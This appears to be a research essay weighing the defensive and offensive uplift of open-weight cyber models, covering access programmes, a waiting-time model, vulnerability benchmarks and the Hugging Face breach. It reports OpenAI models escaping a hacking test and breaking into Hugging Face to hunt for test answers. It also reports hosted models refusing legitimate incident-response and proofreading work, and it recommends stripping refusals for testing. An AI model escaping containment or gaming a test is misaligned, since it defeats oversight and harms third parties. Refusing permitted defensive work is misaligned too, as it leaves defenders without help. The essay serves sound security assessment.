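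OpenAI divides Daybreak into Blue, which offers its main models for common defensive work, and Red, which gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September 2026. It also promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, with priority for water systems, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and others with few security staff. The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of Red customers in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

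Entry to the Blue tier can be easy. Max Justicz, a robotics executive who studies security as a hobby, joined by uploading a photo of his driver's licence, Fernholz reported in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for bugs at least as bad as one he had once found in the same code. Two hours later he had a severe flaw, now patched, that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. An open model of similar ability would add little for a defender like Justicz. But he thinks OpenAI has since made Blue worse at finding flaws, so an assessor who tested the programme in July might overstate the help it gives now.

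An easy entry check could help attackers too. A criminal with someone else's licence might pass, although OpenAI could still notice and close the account. An assessor who lists Daybreak only among the defenders' substitutes assumes that its vetting works.

These programmes are small compared with the need their operators describe. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing has roughly 200 members, and Daybreak has 2,000 organisations and workspaces. If none belongs to both, the total is about 2,200, or about 1% of 200,000, the lowest reading of "hundreds of thousands". The comparison is rough because Anthropic has not published a membership figure for its new tiers and a workspace may hold many people.

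Counting a programme's members also understates the protection it provides. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. If Microsoft uses a restricted model to repair Windows, a hospital outside the programmes benefits when it installs the update. The programmes may cover a large part of widely shared software but leave the hospital's own booking system untouched. An open release should therefore get more credit for helping to defend the booking system than for helping to defend Windows.

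### Routes for attackers

Without a release, attackers can still get a model's capabilities in ways that defenders cannot lawfully use. They can steal the weights, buy access to a hosted model through an intermediary who conceals the real customer, or distil the model by training another one on its answers. Commey lists these methods alongside leaks, independent development and foreign releases, but does not estimate how often any of them succeeds. If a developer's security is poor, the best-resourced attackers may already have a substitute for the release.

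It is therefore uncertain whether attackers generally wait longer than defenders. Defenders can join programmes set up to exclude attackers, but attackers can break the law, and some defenders face rules like the one that bars the bank from using Chinese models.

### Commey's model of waiting times

Commey quantifies these differences with a model in which, if a developer withholds a system, each group has a constant rate of obtaining an adequate substitute. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey sets the rate at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These values illustrate the model and are not estimates from data.

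With rate λ, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt). Releasing the model removes the wait, so it adds capability only in the cases where the group would still have been waiting. If q is how useful the model is to the group, the expected capability that a release adds at time t is

q × exp(−λt).

If q = 1 for everyone and the horizon is one year, sophisticated attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, so the release adds 0.39. Defenders have a 50% chance, so it adds 0.50 for them. Opportunistic attackers with no other route find substitutes at a rate near zero, so it adds about 1.0 for them.

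| Group | Rate per year | Added after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When attackers and defenders can both get substitutes for a model, the side that would wait longer for one gains more from the release. Withholding the model may delay a volunteer software maintainer more than the foreign intelligence agency it is meant to stop. This difference in delay is the best argument for counting defensive uses when leaked and rival models are available.

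But the figures do not show that the developer should publish. Defenders gain 0.50, while the two groups of attackers gain 0.39 and 1.0. If a unit of capability did as much harm in an attacker's hands as good in a defender's, the release would do nearly three times as much harm as good. In practice the groups differ. There may be far more defenders, or a few sophisticated attackers may do most of the damage. Commey therefore multiplies each group's gain by the harm that group causes or prevents, and adds a penalty for being unable to recall the weights. A fuller version of the model compares four release policies, and each comes out best under some assumptions.

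The ranking of defenders above sophisticated attackers is also fragile. In Commey's baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to those attackers (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). This changes the one-year figures to 0.43 for the attackers and 0.47 for defenders. At those rates, defenders gain more only if the model is at least 78% as useful to them as it is to sophisticated attackers.

Trusted-access programmes could reverse the ranking. In the model, a new route to a substitute adds its rate to the group's total. A programme that added more than 0.25 a year to the defenders' rate would bring their average wait below that of sophisticated attackers. Even a slow programme, one that would take just under four years on average to provide a substitute by itself, would be enough. Commey works through a more extreme case, with a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, in which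 a release adds 0.82 to the attackers' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'.

### Shared shocks and partial substitutes

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders obtain substitutes independently. In practice one event often supplies both, as when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Shared releases do not change the 0.39 or the 0.50, because each depends only on its own group's waiting time, but they do change how often withholding leaves attackers with the capability and defenders without it. With Commey's rates and independent waits, the probability of this after one year is 30%. Suppose instead that defenders get a substitute only from public releases, which arrive at a rate of 0.70 and reach attackers at the same time, and that attackers also have private routes that add 0.25 to their rate. The average waits are the same as before, but the probability falls to 11%. An assessor who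 ignores shared releases will therefore overestimate how often withholding leaves only attackers with the capability.

The model's assumption that a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing causes a different error. Semgrep's test suggests that by July 2026 defenders already had a cheap open tool for finding some flaws but no open model that matched Mythos at writing exploits. Counting GLM-5.2 as a full substitute would imply that a Mythos-like open model added nothing, while counting it as no substitute would credit the new model with finding flaws that GLM-5.2 could have found. Estimating each task separately is better. Commey acknowledges that partial substitutes would require a more complicated model.

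A constant chance of success also poorly describes how open models catch up. If rivals tend to publish a comparable model about half a year after a closed one appears, almost nobody has a substitute in the first month, but nearly everybody who can run the model has one after a year. In that case, the release matters a great deal for several months and little afterwards. A constant chance produces an exponential curve, which spreads the benefit over a much longer period.

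### A baseline that moves

Commey reports that the UK AI Security Institute's latest estimate, from July 2026, found the leading open-weight systems performing about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. The institute's internal tests between January and September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. The newer range rests partly on a few simulated networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence than its set of 70 narrower tasks. The lag describes test performance, not how long a given hospital or gang needs to obtain and use a model.

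Costs have also changed. The institute estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. These are advertised prices and leave out staff, equipment and any later repairs. Still, a model that was too expensive for a volunteer or an opportunistic attacker last year may be an adequate substitute this year.

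Each strong open release therefore changes the baseline for the next one. A second model of the same ability adds little risk and little defensive benefit, because attackers and defenders could already download the first.

Publicly available substitutes also limit a common argument about hostile states. Commey argues that if a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding another model does not take that capability away but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. This is sound if the state stole its model or built one in secret. If the state downloaded a public model, defenders who can run it also have a substitute, so the credit for a new release's defensive uses shrinks along with its risk.

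Small additions can add up over a series of open releases, which also worried Wallace and colleagues. Suppose the hardware shop follows its five-minute lock pick with eight new ones, each half a minute faster than the last, so that the final pick opens the door in one minute. Each new pick's assessment would show an uplift of half a minute, and none would show the total reduction of four minutes. The householders' gains accumulate in the same way, because each pick makes it a little easier to test a lock.

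An assessor can use two baselines. Comparing the new model with the best alternatives available on its release date isolates what this developer adds. Comparing it with the alternatives available on a fixed earlier date, such as the start of the year, shows how much all the releases since then have together changed what attackers and defenders can do. The second comparison should not make one developer responsible for everything its rivals published, but it can show that the field has crossed a limit that no single release crossed.

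When forecasting the baseline, an assessor should attach a probability and a date to expected substitutes instead of treating them as already available. The four-to-seven-month lag is short partly because developers keep publishing, so a developer who cites it as evidence that somebody will soon publish an equivalent model is assuming that others will not hold back. Anthropic gave a reason to expect substitutes in June 2026, when it predicted that many companies would have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

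## Measuring help with finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

Once an assessor knows what else attackers and defenders could use, she can measure how much better each would do with the new model. Software vulnerabilities are a good place to start because she can check the model's answers. A tester can give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw. But after finding a flaw, attackers still have to exploit it and defenders still have to fix it.

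### The steps of the work

*CyberDualEval* (2026) divides each of 430 tasks from vulnerable software into three phases. Security analysis explains the flaw and its cause. A proof of concept is an input or procedure showing that the flaw is real and reachable. An exploit turns the flaw into something an attacker wants, such as unauthorised access. The paper warns that public code collections use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so an assessor should check what a test rewarded before quoting its score. Defenders also have to write and install a patch.

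| Step | What a defender gets from it | What an attacker gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | A place to start the repair | A place to start the attack |
| Confirm it with a proof of concept | No time wasted on false alarms, and a way to test the patch | No time wasted on dead ends |
| Write an exploit | Sometimes, proof that the flaw is serious | The means to break in |
| Write a patch | The repair | Little, though a published patch can show where the flaw was |
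| Install the patch | Protection | Nothing |

A model that gets better only at finding and confirming flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Better exploit writing mostly helps attackers, while better patch writing mostly helps defenders, but only after someone validates and deploys the patch, as Commey points out.

A single score for "cyber capability" hides these differences, and most published scores measure attackers' skills more than defenders'. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models independently of their developers, but it tests vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography. A model could improve a lot at these tasks without getting any better at writing patches.

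Progress on the steps can also be uneven. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Semgrep tested both models on finding flaws the same day, and GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, slightly below GLM-5.2's 26.8% (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results*, 2026). Semgrep cautioned that the drop might be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, an assessor who averaged the two results would report a moderate improvement in cyber skills and miss that most of it may benefit attackers.

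### How well open-weight models find flaws

Most tests of detection come from companies that sell security tools. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports a test in which models searched real open-source applications for missing access checks. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, the best Claude model 37%, and the next-best open-weight model 23%. The open-weight models were given the code, a description of the flaw and a suggested way to search. Two closed models scored higher than either GLM-5.2 or the best Claude model when run in Semgrep's own harness, which also listed the points where requests enter an application and directed the model to them.

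The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of a model's reports that are correct, with recall R, the share of the real flaws that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When Semgrep reran the benchmark in August, GLM-5.2 had an F1 of 26.8% (82.6% precision, 16.0% recall), down from 39% in June. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at 36.9%, while Claude Opus 5, a newer closed model, scored 65.6%. The two-point lead in June is therefore poor evidence that open models had caught up, and by August they clearly trailed on this task.

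F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which suits neither attackers nor defenders. If a hospital's developers scan their booking system and find 16% of its flaws, they leave 84% in place. An intruder who runs the same scan may need only one flaw from the 16%. High precision with low recall is therefore more useful to the intruder than to the developers, unless they have already fixed the flaws the scan would find.

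Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, tested eight models on Fider, an open-source application for collecting user feedback. All eight ran in the same harness, which the authors' security company, Hacktron, uses in its products. Fider's maintainers had fixed 15 flaws after the models' stated training cutoffs, so no model should have seen the patches. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each found 11 of the 15. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 found eight, GLM-5.2 seven, Kimi K2.7 six and MiniMax M3 three. All of them missed one critical flaw that would have let a stranger take over accounts.

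Hacktron's test separates the effect of the model from that of its harness better than Semgrep's does. GPT-5.5 found only seven flaws when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool, so changing the harness made as much difference as replacing GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2. But the test covers one small application and counts only the flaws that models found, so false reports don't lower a model's score.

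AISLE, a vendor whose AI system has found flaws in many open-source projects, ran a larger test. For *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) selected 95 of those flaws and asked ten cheaper models to find them again, with four scans each. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, found 62. The larger version of gpt-oss, the model whose attack skills Wallace and colleagues had tested for OpenAI, found 52. The best of the small closed models found 65, and the group did not test any leading closed models. The scores probably overstate the abilities of all ten models, because the benchmark specified which files to examine and included only flaws that an AI system had already found.

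Results also depended on the programming language. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript and 31% of those in C, the language of the test's infrastructure programs, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. An assessor might reasonably credit a model like DeepSeek V4 Flash with more help to the owners of web applications than to the maintainers of infrastructure, but would have to make the same distinction when assessing its help to attackers.

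The results differ for harder flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models each made 18 attempts to find six flaws associated with Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times and Claude Opus 4.7 once. Kimi K2, an open-weight model older than Kimi K3, never succeeded, but it cost $3.50 to run, compared with $60.87 for GPT-5.5.

The largest discoveries have come from closed models. Techzine reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos, and Max Justicz used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the severe flaw in Ubuntu's servers. These cases show what defenders might do with an open model of the same ability, but they don't count as defensive benefits of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 because they don't show what those models would have found in the same code.

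### Exploits and patches

In July 2026 Semgrep's Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. A month later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 ranked third on ExploitBench among the models it tested, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't directly contradict Dennison, but an assessor should not rely on his remark when assessing a model released after it.

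The closest thing to a two-sided test is by Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, who work at two companies and a German research centre. They used five software environments. Some contained real flaws that the group had privately reported and that nobody had yet patched, and one was a variant the group had constructed. For each flaw, a model had up to three hours to write an exploit and, separately, up to three hours to write a repair. Programs checked the results and gave partial credit from 0 to 1. A repair also had to leave the software working. These are the average scores of five of the seven systems:

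| Model | Weights | Exploit score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 0.044 | 0.217 |

GLM-5.3 almost matched Opus 5 at exploits and had the best repair score of all seven systems. Kimi K3 was nearly as good at exploits but scored less than half as high on repairs. Exploit scores alone would make the two open-weight models look similar.

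The scores can't show whether GLM-5.3 helps attackers more than defenders, because exploits and repairs are scored differently. Comparing models on the same score is safer. Kimi K3 was already public when Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, so it belongs in the baseline. GLM-5.3 scored 0.074 higher than Kimi K3 on exploits and 0.185 higher on repairs. If the pattern held in larger tests, it would be a good argument for giving the release some credit for helping defenders. But each average comes from nine combinations of environment and instructions, so a single repair that worked or failed could change the repair average considerably.

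Heldt and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public, this time with closed models. In the same harness, GPT-5.3-Codex successfully attacked 161 and repaired 175, while GPT-5.5 attacked 201 and repaired 178, a gain of 40 attacks and three repairs. The weaker model had less room to improve at repairs than at attacks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a better model improves exploits and repairs equally.

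A patch that stops one exploit may not stop the next. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit had stopped working, and another exploit succeeded at 92 of them. When an attacker and a defender took turns, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That figure overstates the attacker's skill, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the program, and the rounds were not independent of each other. The models also overestimated their own repairs. In nine of the 12 cases where a model claimed to have completely repaired an unpublished flaw, the repair received less than full marks.

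Defenders may be able to narrow the gap by using what they know about their own systems. Telling the models where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments and left the other two unchanged. A system owner's staff often have this information, which an outsider might lack.

Repairing software also takes ordinary software engineering skill, and independent testers found open models further behind in this area. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out. But it did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had built itself so that models could not have seen the answers.

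### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of AI systems that repair software is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, and its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% found and 68% patched.

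These percentages describe all seven finalists together. A flaw counted if any team found it, so no single system found 54 of the 63 flaws or patched 43. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reported finding 28 flaws and patching 19. An organisation running one of these systems should expect results closer to Trail of Bits' than to the combined total.

Finding many of the flaws did not require AI. In *SoK*, a study of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs for up to six hours at a time, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and the group credits language models with most of that improvement. For an assessor whose baseline includes fuzzers, 22 is a better measure of the extra help than the 54 they found in total. The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in 2025,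 and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which teams patched 12.

Zhang and colleagues had people check patches that had passed every automatic test. Claude Code, using a 2025 model, had produced such patches for 53 flaws, and the reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. An assessor who relied on automatic tests alone would have overcounted Claude Code's correct patches by about 60%. Among the finalists, the winner, Team Atlanta, submitted accurate patches 84% of the time, and third-placed Theori did so 32% of the time.

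The challenge provides little direct evidence about open-weight models, since the teams mostly used closed ones. Two teams trained open models for the contest, but only one used its model. Teams submitted inputs that trigger a flaw and did not have to write exploits, so the contest did not measure the step that matters most to attackers. The finalists did agree to publish their systems, so an assessor could put a new open-weight model into one of them and repeat the defensive tasks.

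### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

A patch prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. Before AI tools became common, researchers estimated how often this happens by looking at how often two people independently found the same flaw.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw was under 1% within 90 days and 5.7% within a year. Over the life of the collection, 40% of the flaws became public. Lawfare cautioned that the collection was small and perhaps atypical.

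Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and got a higher figure, estimating that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system in 2016 and 2017. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported that a July 2017 version of the study put the rate for Android and two browsers at 15 to 20% within a year. The two teams studied different flaws, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

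In slides for a conference session with Herr and colleagues, Ablon and Bogart gave two explanations for a low rate of rediscovery. Flaws may be so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case a patch leaves attackers plenty of others. Or flaws may be hard to find, in which case few attackers would have found the patched one. Under either explanation, most patches prevent little harm.

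A released model could change this because attackers and defenders would search with the same tool. Something similar has already happened with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its documentation now says that several researchers regularly find the same flaws with AI, often on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that such flaws are "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reported. A kernel maintainer writing on LWN, a Linux news site, said that duplicate reports now came in daily, which had never happened before. These accounts describe people who report flaws, and nobody knows how often criminals find the same ones, though the maintainer thought criminals could.

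Vendors' tests also suggest that models tend to find and miss the same flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, when the models got a short briefing on each program, all ten found the same 21 of the 95 flaws and all missed another 11. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), five models searched one difficult program with 27 flaws. All five found the same four, only some found another four, and none found the other 19. Many of the missed flaws depended on permission checks spread across several parts of the program.

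But two people running the same model won't get identical results. Semgrep scanned the difficult program five times with each model. On average, one scan with GLM-5.2 found about four of the 27 flaws, while all five scans together found about six. Simecek and colleagues found that a single scan caught, on average, 68% of what four scans did. A volunteer maintainer who scans once may therefore miss flaws that an attacker finds by scanning repeatedly with the same model.

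More overlap makes each patch more useful, but it does not make the release more beneficial by the same amount. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and without the release attackers would find six of them in the next year. The new model finds 50, including those six, for anyone who runs it. If the owner patches all 50 in time, the release has saved her from only six flaws, because attackers would not have found the other 44 without the model. An assessor who credits the release with preventing 50 attacks is including 44 that the release itself made possible.

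If the owner never runs the model, attackers have 50 flaws to use instead of six. An owner who does run it still has a problem if the model's results vary. If each person who runs it finds a random 50 of the 100 flaws, the owner patches only about half of those an attacker finds. The attacker is left with about 25, roughly four times as many as without the release.

The result depends on the baseline. If attackers would have found the same 50 flaws anyway through private access to a rival model, the owner's patches could prevent harm from all 50.

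### A test that scores both sides

A fair test would give the attacker and the defender the same model, harness, and budget of time and money. The testers should first remove the model's refusals, as an attacker would and a defender may, or the comparison will partly measure the model's safeguards. They should use flaws that the model could not have seen during training, such as Hacktron's recently patched ones or the unpublished ones that Heldt and colleagues used. For each flaw, they should separately score finding it, confirming it, exploiting it and patching it. To measure uplift, they should repeat the test with the best model already available.

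To score a patch, testers should check that the flaw is gone and the program still works, have a person read the change, and then let the attacker try again with access to the patch. Zhang et al. and Heldt et al. show how many bad patches would pass if testing ended earlier.

False reports should count as a cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends comparing the cost of the entire process at a fixed quality of result, because a cheap model that produces more false candidates can cost more overall. In Semgrep's August test, GLM-5.2 cost 23 cents for each real flaw it found, and 82.6% of its reports were correct. If a maintainer's time costs $100 an hour and each report takes an hour to check, checking costs about $121 per real flaw, so the price of the model hardly matters. In *HoF-Bench*, models given the briefing produced 4.1 reports for every listed flaw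 they found. If the extra reports were all worthless, checking would cost $410 per real flaw. An attacker also has to discard false reports, but he can stop once he finds a flaw that works.

Equal budgets are a useful starting point, but testers should also vary the number of scans because real budgets differ. For a volunteer's project, a test in which the defender scans once and the attacker ten times would be more informative than one in which both scan four times, though the equal test might be more informative for a bank that scans its code every night.

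Testers should also keep the results for each flaw instead of reporting only totals, because totals don't show how many exploitable flaws remain unpatched. Suppose two models each exploit 35 of 100 flaws and patch 30. The first patches 30 of the 35 flaws it can exploit, which leaves five open to attack. The second patches only ten of the flaws it can exploit, which leaves 25, and its other 20 patches fix flaws it can't exploit.

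Even a good test of this kind measures what a model does alone. Heldt and colleagues say they measured autonomous performance, not how much people improve with a model's help. Evidence of how much a model helps people has to come from actual use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares published vulnerabilities at the companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing with those at other companies, before and after the programme began in April 2026. The comparison is difficult because types of flaw that AI is good at finding made up 36.3% of the Glasswing companies' published vulnerabilities and 19.8% of those at the non-Chinese comparison companies.

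An assessor could use the same design for an open-weight model, but only if some defenders get it before others. Once the weights are public, every company can use them, so no group without access remains for comparison. A developer who wants credit for defensive uses would therefore benefit from giving some defenders early access and recording what they find, how many of their patches hold up and how many of their reports are false.

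## Measuring help with threat analysis and incident response

Fixing software flaws closes some of the ways into a network, but defenders also have to detect intruders who still get in, find out what they did and remove them. In a large organisation, this is the job of the security operations centre, a team that watches the organisation's computers for signs of attack.

The team spends much of its time on triage, deciding which of the day's alerts deserve attention. When an alert looks serious, analysts read the computer logs of which programs ran and who connected, and examine any malware the intruder left. From these they work out how the intruder got in, which machines he reached and which passwords he took. They also track attacker groups by comparing the methods described in published reports with what they see on their own network.

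Models help here mostly by saving time. An hour saved while the intruder still has access may prevent damage. After the team locks the intruder out, saving an hour mostly reduces labor costs, unless the analysis finds a hidden way back in or a stolen password that still works.

### Refusals and private data

The logs an analyst gives a model may contain customers' details and working passwords. An organisation that cannot send such data to another company can still run a model on its own machines and train it on its own alerts.

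Hosted models also refuse some of this work, because a request to explain an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, 2026, it said its filters would trigger on some requests "that we know are likely benign", The Stack reported. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 handed routine incident-response and forensic tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said such handovers happen in under 5% of sessions, but that average over all users doesn't show how often they happen to people who investigate attacks for a living.

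An open-weight model may also refuse, but its user can train the refusals away. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thought the leading Chinese open models appeared to have no such restrictions in the first place, whereas Fable 5 would not proofread his article.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face found an intruder in the systems that process the datasets its users upload. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a hacking test and were looking for the test's answers, although Hugging Face did not know this when it investigated.

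Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alerts. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that system connected the signals that revealed the break-in. However, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the longer timeline that the company published on July 27 shows that several security tools had raised signals, but nothing combined them or raised their priority during the attack. The attacker first acted early on July 9 and last acted on the afternoon of July 13, after the security team cut off the attacker's network access.

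The responders then had a record of more than 17,000 events to explain. Some of it came from the recovered logs of an outside server that the attacker had used as a base. The responders wanted to rebuild the order of events, list the traces that would identify the attack elsewhere, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face began with hosted models. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not at first say whose models these were, but its later report named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

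The team switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had published a month earlier, and ran a compressed version on its own servers. Among other tasks, the model decoded the attacker's messages, which the attacker had split into pieces, scrambled with a key and compressed. According to noze, the responders reproduced the attacker's scheme and found four times as many passwords, access keys and other secrets in the logs as a simple search had.

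Hugging Face said the models let it do in hours what would usually take days. It concluded that the attacker had read five datasets connected with hacking tests and had not altered any public models. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. No attacker data, including the credentials in it, left Hugging Face's systems during the analysis with GLM-5.2.

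### How much credit the case supports

Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to analyse the logs of an attack on it is the best-documented example of defenders gaining from such a model, and supporters of open weights cite it often. But it is one incident, and the victim is the only source for the time saved. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had opposed restrictions on them before the attack, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. OpenAI has since confirmed much of the story from the attacker's side. But no second team analysed the same logs by hand or with another model, so nobody can check whether the model cut the work from days to hours.

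Even if the comparison is accurate, it overstates the uplift from GLM-5.2 because its baseline is the usual way of working, which was not the best alternative. Hugging Face could have tried an older open-weight model such as gpt-oss. Suppose the investigation would have taken 72 hours by hand, ten with the older model and six with GLM-5.2. The release of GLM-5.2 would then have saved four hours, and earlier releases would account for the other 62. CAISI's assessment gives some reason to think GLM-5.2 was better than the older models. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but it did not test the models on a job like this one.

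An assessor also has to estimate what harm the faster analysis prevented. Most of the value probably came from identifying the exposed credentials. If responders had relied on the simple search, they would have missed three-quarters of the secrets in the logs, and an attacker could have returned with any that still worked. But Hugging Face also began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. A company that replaces every secret does not need to know which ones an intruder took, though replacing them all may interrupt its services. The decoding may therefore have prevented a second break-in, or only some disruption.

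The attacker's behaviour makes the harm even harder to estimate. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the July 27 report, told Forlini that the agent issued every destructive command to the company's cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang would have been less careful, and faster analysis might have helped much more against one.

Hugging Face's team first tried to send the logs to hosted services, so data privacy did not decide its choice of model. If a hospital's rules forbid sending logs to such services, an open-weight model might be its only option, and an assessor could credit the released model with all the help it gives beyond what older open models could provide.

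The case justifies some credit for GLM-5.2, for defenders who were refused elsewhere and could run it. That credit does not carry over to each later release, because GLM-5.2 is now part of the baseline. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August, it wrote that the world needed an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, Axios reported. But the scores it published were for CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and both test work on software vulnerabilities. Crediting GLM-5.3 for incident response would require evidence that it reads logs or decodes payloads better than GLM-5.2 does.

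### Better access to closed models

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, took the case as proof that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an incident. The filters that stopped its responders also stop some attackers, so a provider that could tell the two apart would solve the problem without releasing a model.

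Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, complained that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way round the filters, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, but in July Anthropic already ran a free programme that relaxed the filters for approved security professionals. It covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, and companies had to apply and let Anthropic retain their data. A team that first ran into the filters in the middle of an attack would have had to wait for approval.

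Providers have since made access easier. OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme within days of revealing its part in the attack, and urged other defenders to apply. Since October, Anthropic's Defense Access tier has covered incident response. The tier's review target is two days, and the whole Hugging Face attack lasted only four and a half days, so it mainly helps defenders who join before an attack.

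Data retention remains an obstacle. Anthropic still requires it by default so that it can look for misuse, though customers who already have an exemption for its most capable models can keep that exemption. The company also plans to let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control. Outside the programme, its ordinary models may stop responding when a user asks them to analyse malware.

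These changes reduce the credit a new open-weight model should get, but the reduction varies by defender. A bank that has joined the programme can use a stronger closed model for the same work, so an open one adds little except a backup if a request is wrongly blocked or the service is suspended. A company that Anthropic turns down gains more from the open model, as does a volunteer who never thought to apply. For alert triage, the credit is small for almost all defenders, because they are allowed to use ordinary hosted models for it and Anthropic says many of its partners already sell products that do it.

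### What the benchmarks measure

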